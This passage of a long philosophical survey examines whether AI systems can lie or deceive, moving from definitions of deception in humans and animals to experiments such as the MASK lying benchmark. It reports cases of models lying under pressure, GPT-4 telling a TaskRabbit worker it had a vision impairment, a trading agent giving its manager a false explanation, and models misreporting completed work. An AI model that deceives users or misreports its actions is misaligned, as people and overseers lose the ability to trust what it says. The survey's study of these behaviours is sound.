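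Someone who thinks that only minds have intentions will also object that the trained signaller, a program with two possible moves, merely behaves as if it intended something. Sahbane and colleagues could accept this objection, because they want to stop programs from learning such policies and so need conditions that a computer can check. Their computer checks the conditions by going through every possible setting of the game. They warn that this may become intractable in larger games, and it would be infeasible for open conversation in English.

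### The character and the model

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, deny that models have intentions and try to explain why they often seem to. On their view, the model plays the character that its prompt describes. A person who says something false may be sincerely mistaken, deliberately deceptive or just making things up. Shanahan and his colleagues think that only the last applies literally to a chatbot, but that the character it plays can do all three. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it tells a user that France are the champions. The model is playing a knowledgeable person from 2018 who is sincerely mistaken. If a crook prompts a model to sell cars for more than they are worth, it plays a dishonest dealer who lies.

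They suggest telling these cases apart by generating the reply many times. If the model is making things up, the answers will vary widely, whereas a sincere mistake will stay much the same. A deceptive character may also be consistent within one conversation, but it has to adapt its falsehoods to what each victim knows. The dealer would lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. An investigator who played both buyers could expose the deception. Regenerating the reply might also have shown whether Big sis Billie's address was a settled part of the character or would have changed from one attempt to the next.

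The character is also less definite than one in a play. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, it gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without committing to an object. If the user gives up and has it generate the solution twice, it may name two different objects. Shanahan and colleagues therefore compare a chatbot to an improvising performer, and describe it as maintaining many possible characters at once, which the conversation gradually narrows down. This makes it hard to say that even the character lied about the object, since no object had been chosen.

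Playing a part does not by itself excuse deception. A con artist who phones people and pretends to work for their bank is playing a part, but he is still lying, because the part serves aims of his own. Shanahan and colleagues think that a model has no such aims, and that a chatbot's behaviour is role play "all the way down". Their view therefore depends on the premise that models lack intentions, though it also gives that premise some support by explaining deceptive-looking behaviour without appealing to intentions.

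Shanahan and colleagues were also writing about base models, which have not had the further training with feedback that commercial chatbots receive. They say it is unclear how well the metaphor survives such training, though they still find it useful. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), which develops the role-play view, allows that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory might narrow the gap between playing a character with desires and having desires. The distinction may also matter little to the victim. Shanahan and colleagues remark that someone tricked by a chatbot into sending real money would find little consolation in knowing that it was only playing a role.

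### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for what people say when they do not care whether it is true. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to lead people away from it, but a student who wants to sound knowledgeable without having done the reading does not. Some philosophers think that a language model is more like the student, because its makers designed it to produce convincing text, which can be true or false. Hicks, Humphries and Slater defend this view, and in *Correction* (2024), a note amending their paper, they say they are not confident that chatbots have any intentions at all.

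"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes two kinds of bullshit. "Hard" bullshit involves an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims, while "soft" bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth. The paper argues that ChatGPT certainly produces at least soft bullshit, because it has no mind and so no concern for truth. Whether it also produces hard bullshit depends on whether it has intentions, perhaps because of how its makers designed it.

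This describes a chatbot that recommends quartz crystals for cancer better than it describes a witness in a Turing test. The persona prompt steers the model away from the truth that it is a program, and a system that reliably avoids a truth is not simply indifferent to it. One could reply that the model is indifferent and only the people who wrote the prompt care about the outcome. But indifference does not rule out deception, since Michael had no view about whether the bridge was safe and still deceived Gertrude. If the model differs from Michael, it is because he intended to convince someone and the model did not.

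### What people say about a lying robot

If ordinary speakers never applied words like "lie" and "deceive" to machines, that would be some evidence that the words imply a mind. Kneer tested this with 399 people in the United States, 333 of whom remained after preregistered exclusions. Each read one version of a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks that she is in her office and does not want anyone to disturb her, so he tells the guest that she is not in the hotel. In half of the versions Ken was an experienced employee, and in the other half an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. In some versions the manager was in her office, and in others she had just left the hotel without Ken knowing, so his statement was accidentally true.

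When the statement was false, 92 per cent of participants said that Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75 per cent said the human had lied and 64 per cent said the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. Most participants in every group also said that Ken intended to deceive the guest. When the statement was false, they attributed this intention to the human and the robot about equally often. When it was true, Kneer's regression coefficients imply that about 97 per cent attributed it to the human and 78 per cent to the robot, a statistically significant difference. Participants blamed the robot about as much as the human.

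Participants also distinguished lying from deceiving, much as the traditional definitions do. Nearly everyone said that Ken deceived the guest when his statement was false. When it happened to be true, fewer than 20 per cent said that he had deceived the guest, but most still thought that he had lied.

The results show that people do not find it absurd to say that a robot lied or intended to deceive. They show less about whether people think that real machines do so, because the story stated what Ken knew and thought. Participants only had to decide what to call a robot's behaviour if it can think, not whether it can. In an older experiment by Coleman and Kay, which Kneer summarises, the speaker's belief that a statement was false did more to make people call it a lie than either the intention to deceive or the statement's actual falsity. A story about a chatbot that left its beliefs open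 might therefore produce quite different answers.

### If the machine has no intentions

If language models lack intentions, the intentional account implies that whenever someone mistakes a chatbot for a person, either another person has used the machine to deceive them or nobody has deceived them.

An example from the encyclopedia shows how a person can use a thing to deceive. A reclusive rabbit lives in Evelyn's garden, and Alyce puts a fake one there to make sure Evelyn believes she is seeing a rabbit. Evelyn sees the fake and telephones Alyce to say that she is looking at a rabbit. Alyce has deceived her, even though Alyce cannot know which of the two Evelyn sees, and nobody would say that the fake rabbit did the deceiving. Similarly, Jones and Bergen could not know which interrogators their machine would fool. On the intentional account, they deceived the ones it did fool, though these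 people had agreed to take part in such a game. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to fool lonely people also deceives them, but without their agreement.

It is less clear that Jones and Bergen lied. According to the encyclopedia, people can lie to one another through a machine, for instance by typing false answers into a bank's cash machine. But the person typing chooses the words, whereas the researchers chose an aim and a character, and the model produced the false sentences. Deceiving, unlike lying, does not require a statement, so it better describes what they did.

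In the case of Big sis Billie, whether anyone at Meta deceived Wongbandue depends largely on what they wanted. If they wanted users to take the character for a real woman, they deceived him, though the "AI" label under her name is evidence that they didn't want this. If they wanted only an entertaining character and never considered that someone might believe in her, then nobody deceived him on the traditional definition. Chisholm and Feehan extend the definition to omissions, so on their view employees also deceived users if they knew that users were making this mistake and deliberately did nothing to correct it. Whether a company is responsible for such a mistake is a separate question.

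Sometimes there may be no person who intended to mislead. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites evaluations in which models misled others in pursuit of some goal, although no researcher had made deception an objective, and calls this deception. Someone who thinks that deceiving requires an intention, and that models have none, must conclude that nobody deceived the people these models misled, just as nobody deceived the vice president who quarrelled with ELIZA.

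## Accounts of deception that need no intention

Biologists often describe animals as deceiving one another, including animals that hardly anyone would credit with intentions. Male *Photinus* fireflies flash as they fly, and females of their species flash back from the ground. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, copy this reply and eat the males that come down to mate. A *Photuris* female presumably doesn't know that she is misleading anyone. But her flash regularly brings males down, and it evolved because it does, which makes it different from wrong directions that a stranger gives in good faith. If something other than an intention separates the firefly from the stranger, it might also separate a chatbot that passes for human from ELIZA.

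### Probabilities in place of beliefs

In his 2010 book *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms analysed deception without mentioning beliefs. On his view, a signal carries information about a state of the world if it changes the probability of that state. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, give his measure of the information that a message *m* carries about a state *q*:

I(m, q) = log₂ ( P(q | m) / P(q) )

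P(q) is the probability of the state before the message, and P(q | m) is its probability given the message. The result is 0 if the message makes no difference, 1 if it doubles the probability and −1 if it halves it. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other. If nine in ten such flashes come from real mates, the probability of a mate given a flash is 0.9, regardless of the male's mental state.

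Skyrms counts misinformation as deception only if the sender sends it systematically and gains by it at the receiver's expense. He adds these conditions to exclude cases like a bird that has a single alarm call for hawks and snakes. When it calls because of a hawk, it also raises the probability of a snake, but only because it has no more specific call. The sender's gain and the receiver's loss are measured against what would have happened if the receiver had known the truth and done what was best for itself. A male firefly who knew that the female flashing at him was a predator would fly on, so he would live and she would go hungry.

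The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis object that a signal can make something false seem more probable to the receiver and still leave them better informed. If a witness correctly tells a detective that one of two brothers committed a burglary, the innocent brother becomes a more likely suspect, but the detective is closer to the truth. Birch explains in *Altruistic Deception* (2019) that Fallis and Lewis prefer to measure the accuracy of all the receiver's probabilities together, using scoring rules that statisticians developed for judging weather forecasts. By this measure, a signal misleads only if it makes the probabilities less accurate overall.

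This amendment deals with the alarm call, but it implies that the predatory firefly's flash is not deceptive. Before the flash, any given patch of grass most likely contains no firefly. The flash correctly rules that out, which makes both a mate and a predator more probable. The male's probabilities therefore become more accurate, even though the flash lures him to a predator that kills him. Fallis and Lewis at first accepted this result. Birch counts it against their proposal, because biologists regard such mimicry as a core example of deception. He also points out that the scoring rules sometimes give conflicting results, and that biologists could hardly apply them in the field. *Animal deception and the content of signals* (Fallis and Lewis 2021) later offered a new account of what signals mean, which is meant to explain how mimicry misleads the receiver.

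### Functions and copies

Artiga and Paternotte think deception should be defined by function rather than by gains and losses. On their account, something is deceptive if it has the function of causing misinformation. For animals, they take a trait's function to be the effect that explains why natural selection kept it. Low-ranking capuchin monkeys sometimes give alarm calls when there is no predator, which distracts the dominant monkeys from food. A monkey that mistakes a bush for a leopard may give the same call, but then the misinformation is accidental. Artiga and Paternotte also want a definition that covers stick insects, which mislead birds without sending a signal, and people, who can mislead by limping.

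Birch objects that Artiga and Paternotte's definition, if it uses Skyrms's notion of misinformation, counts the honest bird with one alarm call for two predators as deceptive. In *Deception as Mimicry* (2023), Artiga and Paternotte respond by replacing "misinformation" with a false representation and adding that deception works by copying. A trait deceptively mimics something else if its function is to put the receiver, by partly copying the original, in the same representational state as the original would, but with false content. The predatory firefly's flash partly copies that of a *Photinus* female, and its function is to make the male respond as though she were there.

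Under the revision, the resemblance between monarch and viceroy butterflies is not deception. Both taste unpleasant, and because they look alike, a bird that has eaten one avoids the other. The bird cannot tell the two species apart, but the resemblance does not have the function of making the bird represent anything falsely. Artiga and Paternotte regard this as hiding the truth rather than deceiving.

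The account fits machines that pass for human rather well, since their text partly copies human writing. The original need not be a particular individual. One moth's caterpillar looks like a snake but not like any known species of snake, and GPT-4.5 imitated a shy young person but not any particular one.

The definition requires a way to decide what the receiver's state represents, which can be difficult. If the firefly's state means "mate", it is false, but if it means "mate or predator", it is true and nobody has deceived him. Artiga and Paternotte leave this question to other theories. According to some of these, a state represents whatever it has the function of detecting. The question is easier with human readers, who can usually say whether they think they are talking to a person.

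The philosopher Vladimir Krstić extends the functional account to human conduct. Women in Renaissance Venice used an extract of belladonna to widen their pupils, which people considered beautiful. Later research suggests that men find large pupils attractive because pupils widen with sexual arousal. If so, the extract worked by giving admirers a false impression of arousal, and people kept using it because it worked. Krstić concludes that the practice's function was to mislead, although the women wanted only to look attractive and could not have known why it worked. He calls such behaviour deceptive and reserves "deceitful" for people who intend to mislead.

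This may seem to make far too much of ordinary life deceptive, including a television presenter's make-up, another of Krstić's examples. He replies that the rival theories of animal deception classify these cases in the same way, and that people do feel tricked when they discover how someone really looks. That agreement won't persuade a critic who thinks all the theories are too broad for people. The belladonna case also depends on the explanation that large pupils attract admirers because they signal arousal, since nobody misled the admirers if they simply liked large pupils.

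### White lies and fair compromises

If deception requires the receiver to lose, nobody can deceive another for the other's own good. Birch's counterexample is the pied babbler, a bird of southern Africa. Adults purr when they bring food, and chicks learn to associate the call with being fed. Hungry chicks respond more, and chicks learn faster if researchers play them the call at every feed. Shortly after the chicks leave the nest, adults also purr without food when another bird has just given an alarm. The young birds move towards the purring adult and away from the predator.

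Birch's own definition classifies this as deception. It has four conditions:

1. The signal makes the receiver behave in a certain way.
2. The receiver behaves that way because doing so pays in some other situation, which the signal makes more probable, and not because it pays in the actual one.
3. The signal is part of a strategy that can pass from one generation to the next.
4. Selection has maintained the strategy partly because of what the receiver's response achieves in the actual situation.

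The young babblers approach because approaching has brought them food, although it now brings them safety. The conditions do not require the sender to gain or the receiver to lose. They also exclude the bird with one alarm call, since fleeing helps whether there is a hawk or a snake.

Skyrms could respond that the receiver's loss matters little. He says so in a footnote, where he suggests calling deception without such a loss "weak". But his account still requires the sender to gain, so it rules out a purely self-sacrificing white lie. Birch admits that the babblers may not be an example of one, because nobody has shown that purring leaves the adults worse off over a lifetime. The babblers do at least show that a signal can exploit a learned response to the learner's advantage. This matters for chatbots because, if deception required a loss to the receiver, a program posing as a nurse would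 not deceive a patient who got good advice from it.

Martínez (2019), in *Deception as cooperation*, raises a different worry, using a game that Skyrms himself used to illustrate deception. There are three equally likely situations, and only the sender can see which one holds. Each of the first two has its own ideal response for the receiver, which gives the receiver 10 points and the sender 2, but would give both players nothing in the other situation. A compromise response gives the receiver 8 and the sender 10 in both. In the third situation, one response gives both players 10. The sender's best plan is to use one signal for the first two situations and another for the third. When one of the first two holds, the shared signal raises the probability of the other from a third to a half and leads the receiver to choose the compromise, so it counts as deceptive under Skyrms's definition.

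The receiver averages about 8.7 points under this plan, less than the 10 that full information would bring but more than the 6.7 available with no signals. Martínez also describes an arrangement exactly halfway between the sender's favourite and the receiver's. Some of its signals still mislead and benefit the sender on Skyrms's definition, and one of them also misleads by Fallis and Lewis's measure. Martínez does not reject Skyrms's definition, but he finds it odd to call a signal manipulation when it belongs to a fair bargain. He argues that one should judge the whole system of signals and responses rather than one signal at a time.

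The later accounts can avoid calling the sender's favourite plan deceptive. The receiver chooses the compromise because it benefits the receiver in both situations that the signal might indicate, so on Birch's definition the signal exploits nothing. Artiga and Paternotte can say that the signal means "the first or the second", which is vague but true.

### A perfect imitator

An invented example shows how these accounts apply to a machine that imitates people. Suppose that people run 90 per cent of the accounts on a platform and bots run the rest. A reader who knows this should start by giving any account a 90 per cent chance of being human. Suppose also that people write colloquially 90 per cent of the time. If each of 1,000 accounts sends one message, people send 810 colloquial ones. If bots write colloquially 30 per cent of the time, they send another 30, so a colloquial message has about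 a 96 per cent chance of coming from a person (810 out of 840). If bots write colloquially as often as people do, they send 90, and the chance is 90 per cent (810 out of 900), the same as before the reader saw the message.

| How often bots write colloquially | Chance that a colloquial writer is human | Chance that a formal writer is human |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 47% |
| 30% of the time | 96% | 56% |
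| 90% of the time | 90% | 90% |

In the middle row, a bot that writes colloquially misinforms the reader because it lowers the probability that it is a bot from 0.10 to about 0.04. In the bottom row, the message changes no probabilities, so on Skyrms's measure a perfect imitator misinforms nobody, even though a reader who takes the bot for a person is just as wrong as before.

The bot also does not deceive by Fallis and Lewis's measure, since probabilities that do not change cannot become less accurate. Nor does it deceive under Birch's definition, which requires the signal to make some other situation more probable. Only the mimicry account still classifies the bot as deceptive, provided that the bot's style has the function of making readers take it for a person. Artiga and Paternotte allow that deception can maintain a false representation as well as produce one. The reader already assumed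 that a person was writing, and the bot's style keeps her from noticing that this is false.

A defender of Skyrms could measure the change in probability from a different starting point, before the signal is sent. A firefly's flawless imitation can then still misinform, because before the flash the male had no reason to expect a mate there. Similarly, a bot's answer to a lonely person's post raises the probability that a human has read the post. This reply is reasonable where the alternative to the message was silence. But it makes the verdict depend on whether the starting probability is taken before or after the account appears, and the formula does not specify which.

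The mimicry account also has a weakness here. The online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* asks whether a predator's signal is still deceptive once it has been "priced in", meaning that receivers already allow for the chance of a predator. A reader who correctly assumes nine-to-one odds that any given user account is human holds no false belief. Most people probably do not read messages that way. Someone who replies with sympathy about the other person's bad day is no longer weighing the odds, and if a bot wrote the message, the mimicry account describes her mistake better than the other accounts do.

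None of the definitions treats what happens to the genuine humans as deception. When no bots wrote casually, a person could prove she was human by doing so, but in the bottom row she can't even improve the odds. Averaged over all messages, the information style gives about the writer falls from about 0.12 bits in the middle row to zero. Similarly, harmless insects that copy a wasp's stripes can make the stripes less effective for wasps. Martínez's advice to look at the whole system of signals is most useful here, because this loss does not appear in any single message. The loss also affects people whom nobody has misled, so it needs separate treatment from the reader's mistake.

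### What gives a chatbot's words a function

An animal's signal gets its function from natural selection. A chatbot's replies also have a history, which can include training, its designers' purposes and commercial competition.

A model trained only to predict the next word may write that it walked the dog this morning, because people write such things. Its training did not depend on whether such sentences misled readers. Training with feedback is different, because readers' reactions help determine which replies become more likely. Misleading raters helped shape the model if they preferred human-sounding replies because they felt that somebody was there, but not if they preferred them because they were easier to read. An experimenter could test this by labelling every reply as a machine's and checking whether raters still preferred the human-sounding ones.

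A designer's purpose is easier to establish. Artiga and Paternotte think that human intentions can give words a function, as when a politician lies. The persona prompt in Jones and Bergen's experiments could give GPT-4.5's remarks about its job the function of misleading interrogators, even if the model intended nothing. On this account the model's output was deceptive, while on the traditional definition, which requires intention, only the researchers deceived anyone. ELIZA's rules had no such function, so both accounts treat the vice president's quarrel with the program as an accident.

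Commercial selection most resembles the belladonna case. Suppose a company tests several versions of a companion chatbot and keeps the one that holds users longest. If that version wins because it lets users think they are talking to a person, misleading them explains why the company kept it. The product would then be deceptive even if everyone involved looked only at the usage figures. Establishing whether Big sis Billie's "I'm REAL" arose this way would require Meta's training and testing records.

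Definitions that require the sender to gain also raise the question of who the sender is. The firefly both sends the signal and eats the male. With a chatbot, the program writes the message but a company collects the subscription, and it's unclear what would count as a gain for the program. One could treat the company as the sender and the program as its means of signalling, but that would not cover a model that misled its own makers. An account based on functions can be applied without establishing who gained, although applying it requires knowledge of the program's history.

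### Two definitions made for AI

In *AI Deception*, a survey of research on the subject, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) adapt the biologists' approach to machines. They define a signal as deceptive if it leads the receiver to act in a way that actually or potentially benefits the sender, the action is rational given what the receiver believes, and that belief conflicts with the sender's own. To exclude ordinary errors, they look for evidence that the signal becomes more likely as the sender gains more from it, recurs in similar circumstances, and changes what receivers believe and do. A model that invents a reference because it cannot look one up has made a mistake, even if users happen to like the reference. It becomes deception when the model reliably produces such references in a way that wins trust.

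The survey is meant to avoid assumptions about minds, but its definition mentions the sender's belief. Someone who thinks language models have no beliefs could not apply it to them without a substitute, such as the behavioural definition Sahbane and colleagues use. The survey's definition also allows the receiver's belief to be true. Sartre's prisoner, whose lie happened to be true, would therefore have deceived the guards if he stood to gain by it.

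In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) defines deception and manipulation by their effect on the person who reads the message. A statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly those in which they have the relevant information and time to reflect. It is manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. Applying this test does not require knowing what the machine believes or who profits. It is hard to imagine Wongbandue endorsing the belief that Billie was real if he had known the facts.

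The two definitions differ on a chatbot that recommends quartz crystals for cancer because of a flaw in its training. Under Tarsney's test the statement is deceptive, since an informed patient would reject it, while Chen and colleagues would call it an error unless the falsehood served some gain. As a definition of "deceive", Tarsney's test seems too broad, because it does not separate deception from honest error. But he offers it to support holding AI to stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to one another. The breadth is easier to defend for that purpose, since a patient who has read bad advice cannot find out what in the training produced it.

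Tarsney's test misses some cases. A perfect imitator's casual style does not change the reader's estimate, which stays at 0.90, although an explicit claim to be human might change it. The test also gives no clear answer about whether a program cares about its users, since people might reflect on that for a long time and still disagree.

Tarsney's definition is more practical for a regulator who has only a transcript. Chen and colleagues' definition is better for testing whether a model has learned to mislead, because researchers can vary what the model gains from a falsehood and see whether it produces the falsehood more often when it gains more.

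## Experiments on models that mislead

When a chatbot tells a user something false, the transcript alone rarely shows whether it misled the user or made a mistake. A doctor who prescribes the wrong drug by mistake may say exactly the same thing to the patient as one who prescribes it for a bribe. To tell them apart, we have to find out which drug each doctor thought was right. Similarly, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that a machine deceives only if it gives someone false information while keeping an accurate representation of the facts. An experiment therefore needs evidence that the model represents one thing as true while it tells the user another.

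Some researchers look for this evidence inside the model. They train a "probe", a simple program that reads the model's internal numbers as the model processes a sentence and predicts whether the sentence is true. Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" reported that this worked. Williams and colleagues relate that Levinstein and Herrmann, who hold that a belief must guide behaviour, found that existing probes did not generalise well. Marks and Tegmark responded in 2024 with new sets of statements, and altered the model's internal numbers to see whether its output changed as it should.

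Probing requires access to a model's internals, which companies seldom give outsiders. Outsiders can instead compare what the model says in different situations.

### How MASK tests for lying

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle in a test of about 1,500 examples. Each example concerns a proposition that anyone can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent (it was 11.4 per cent). The model receives a human-written "pressure prompt" that describes a situation where a false answer would be useful. A hypothetical prompt might ask the model to draft a press statement for an official who claims to have almost abolished poverty.

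The researchers also ask the model about the poverty rate three times without pressure. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions about related details. A second language model reads all the responses and records what each implies about the proposition, treating hedges such as "some people say" as implying nothing. The researchers count the answers given without pressure as the tested model's belief only if those answers are consistent. If the statement under pressure contradicts that belief, the tested model has lied.

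This comparison does not use the official facts. A model that wrongly believes the rate was 4 per cent, and says so in the press statement, is inaccurate but honest. If it believed the rate was 4 per cent but wrote 11.4 per cent, it would have lied even though the figure was true, like Sartre's prisoner. A model with no consistent belief cannot lie on this test. Some of those cases might still count as deception on Carson's wider definition, which requires only that deceivers lack the belief they convey.

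Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, and these are the lie rates they list for ten of them:

| Model | Examples in which it lied |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.9% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 43.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4% |
| o3-mini | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |

A model with a low lie rate may still seldom answer honestly, because it can also evade the question, refuse or show no consistent belief. No model was plainly honest in more than 46 per cent of examples, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have done one of these other things in at least 27 per cent. Small gaps in the table also mean little. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 differ by about 15 examples, and when Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, they disagreed with the automatic labels about one time in seven.

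Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more factually accurate but lied more. The rank correlation with computing power was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. The scoring may explain part of the second figure, because larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often and so had more chances to lie. If a small model has consistent beliefs in half of the examples and a large one in nine-tenths, and each lies in 40 per cent of those, their lie rates will be 20 and 36 per cent, though neither is more inclined to lie. Even so, the result doesn't support the hope that models will become honest just by becoming more knowledgeable.

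### What a contradiction under pressure shows

Ignorance does not easily explain these results, since the model gave a different answer when nothing was at stake. The results less clearly show an intention to mislead. Ren and colleagues adopt the traditional definition of lying but do not test whether the model intends anyone to believe its statement. They treat that intention as part of the scenarios, because people write press statements and grant proposals to be believed.

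The model could also be doing as it was told. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises the six kinds of pressure prompt in MASK. Some prompts create a situation in which a well-known fact is inconvenient. Others are requests to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, stand by a falsehood the model has already produced, or write disinformation. The last kind gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. The researchers usually don't need belief questions for this kind, because the facts are in the prompt.

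A model that writes disinformation on request may be following instructions, just as it would if asked for a limerick. One experiment in the MASK paper fits this explanation. Ren and colleagues added a single instruction to be honest and truthful before each pressure prompt, and the honesty score rose by 12.2 percentage points for Llama-2-7B, an older model, and by 8.8 for a larger version of it. Instructions clearly affect how often these models lie, although they still told many lies when instructed to be honest.

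Ren and colleagues left out prompts such as "Say that the Moon is made of cheese" because the answer would deceive nobody. That is sensible for measuring lying, but such prompts would have made a useful comparison. If a model contradicted its beliefs about the Moon as readily as it did in the press statement, obedience would explain both. If it complied less often with the harmless request, something about the situation must have made the difference.

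Ren and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o would admit to its lies. After each response to a pressure prompt, they asked a follow-up question meant to take the model out of its role. Its answers matched the benchmark's label in 83.6 per cent of the cases labelled either honest or lying. A model that confessed every time would have matched in about half of those cases or more, so the result is better than chance, though less impressive than it first looks. It is also not fully independent evidence, because a model that answers the neutral question correctly can probably tell, once the pressure is off, that its earlier statement was false. Its admission confirms that it had the information, but not why it said otherwise.

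Another experiment examined whether models that appear to prefer honesty lie less. The researchers had models choose between possible outcomes, including ten honest and ten dishonest acts. In one of the dishonest acts, an AI tells a bank's customer service representative that it is human. Models that ranked the honest acts higher tended to lie less under pressure. The correlation was moderate, at −0.52 when the researchers included examples without a consistent belief. This suggests that lying under pressure is part of a broader pattern in how a model responds, not just a reaction to the wording of these prompts.

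The same method could show whether a machine that passes for human contradicts itself. If GPT-4.5 says it is an AI when asked neutrally but says it is a student when given a persona prompt, it contradicts itself in the way MASK measures. This would not show whether the model meant anyone to believe it was a student.

### Anecdotes, chimpanzees and a hired worker

Before tests on this scale existed, the most famous evidence of a deceptive chatbot was a single episode, described in the documentation that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

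Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, add that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and also operated the website for the model, which could not browse. Retellings often omit both facts. The prompts and full transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what hints the model received. The episode suggests that GPT-4 could produce a suitable lie, but it does not show how often the model would do so or how much of the idea came from the model.

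Summerfield and colleagues think much research on deceptive AI resembles the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee, Washoe, who learned to use 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Nobody had worked out how often she would produce such an apt pair of signs by chance. Herb Terrace, who had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, recorded every session and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly demanding an orange. Funding for this research disappeared after Terrace published his results.

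The comparison is aimed mainly at research on "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers do not share. But several of the studies are about misleading people, and the criticisms apply directly to those. One criticism is that researchers rely on striking examples. In an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, a model managing a stock portfolio traded on an insider tip and then, in some runs, gave its manager a false explanation. The researchers themselves called this an existence proof and drew no conclusion about how often such behaviour would occur in practice.

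Summerfield and colleagues also complain that many studies have no proper control condition. Researchers compare a model with perfect behaviour, which any system that sometimes makes random errors will fail to match. In many experiments, a model receives two conflicting instructions within a sinister story and then vacillates between them. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless story, such as one where the model has instructions to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model vacillates there too, the sinister details do not explain the vacillation.

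Finally, they object to describing models in terms of minds when a simpler description would do. In one study, a model playing an assistant at an electric vehicle company wrote favourable comments about the company at its employer's request. When an auditor later asked about unethical requests, the model did not mention this one, and the researchers called this spontaneous deception. But the model may not have classed the request as unethical. The researchers could have settled this with a neutral question of the sort MASK uses, by describing the request to the model without the audit and asking whether it was unethical.

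Some of the work that Summerfield and colleagues discuss fails their test, but they commend Thilo Hagendorff's *Deception abilities emerged in large language models*, published in PNAS in 2024, for its careful statistics and well-established methods. Hagendorff adapted false-belief tasks from psychology. In the classic version, someone puts an object away and leaves the room, another person moves it, and a child has to say where the first person will look. Hagendorff used written scenarios to test whether models could understand false beliefs and induce them in others. The results are good evidence that models can work out how to mislead someone, but a model that picks the misleading option in a story might still be honest with its own users.

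### How researchers can reply

Researchers who rely on single cases can answer that one case is enough to show that something is possible, and that the possibility matters when the danger is serious. They have a point, since one well-documented lie refutes the claim that a model never lies to its users. Summerfield and colleagues reply with the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One bad call does not show whether the player cheated or misjudged the ball, and only a pattern of calls would settle it. Their example is strongest when the single case could have an innocent explanation, as in the electric vehicle study. It is weaker when the model has written down its reasons, as in the insider-trading experiment, where the model wrote beforehand that it could not admit to using inside information.

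Summerfield and colleagues accept that such written reasoning is suggestive but point out that it may reflect only part of the process that produces the answer. They also concede that their analogy fails in one way: apes, unlike models, were not getting better at language every few months. A study with every possible control might appear only after the models it describes are obsolete. They still think researchers have put too much emphasis on speed.

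Another reply is that a model that lies only on instruction is already dangerous. Summerfield and colleagues think such a model is less worrying than one that tends to deceive on its own, because a fully compliant model can be told what to do. That may reassure the person giving the instructions, but it doesn't protect the person on the other end of the conversation, who usually didn't write them. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to deceive a lonely man, it doesn't help the man that the chatbot would have been honest if the fraudster had asked it to be.

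MASK appeared in March 2025, four months before this critique, and meets several of its demands. It defines lying, includes a neutral condition for comparison, and reports how often models lie across many situations instead of offering examples. It falls short on the harmless cover story and on showing that nobody had in effect asked for the lie. The study of activation steering, from December 2025, builds on MASK and comes closer to meeting the demand for controls. It changes a model's internal activations to make the model more honest, so the same model can answer the same prompts with and without the change. MASK includes a comparison of this kind, in which the intervention raised the honesty scores of the two Llama-2 models by 6.6 and 13.1 points. Such a result connects the lying to something inside the model, which a transcript cannot do, but it doesn't show that this something is an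 intention.

### Developers' tests and GPT-6.1 Astra

Since late 2025, developers have been testing for a more ordinary kind of dishonesty, in which a model is given a long task, such as repairing a program, and misreports what it did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model it released in September, has a section on deceptive interactions with users, with one test on coding and another on a broken search tool.

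A test of this sort can avoid two difficulties with MASK. If a search tool fails, the failure appears in the session record, so researchers can establish that the information was available to the model without questioning it. And a user who asks for a report on finished work wants a true one, so a model that gives a false report is not obeying the user. The model could still be making an error, since it may lose track of a failure in a long session or treat it as unimportant. Asking it afterwards whether anything went wrong would help to separate these cases.

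A model can also give a false report without any wish to mislead. *AI Deception* lists badly specified rewards as one cause of deception, meaning training that rewards something other than what the developers want. If graders gave higher marks to work that looked complete, training would favour reports that leave out failures, and a functional account would class those reports as deceptive.

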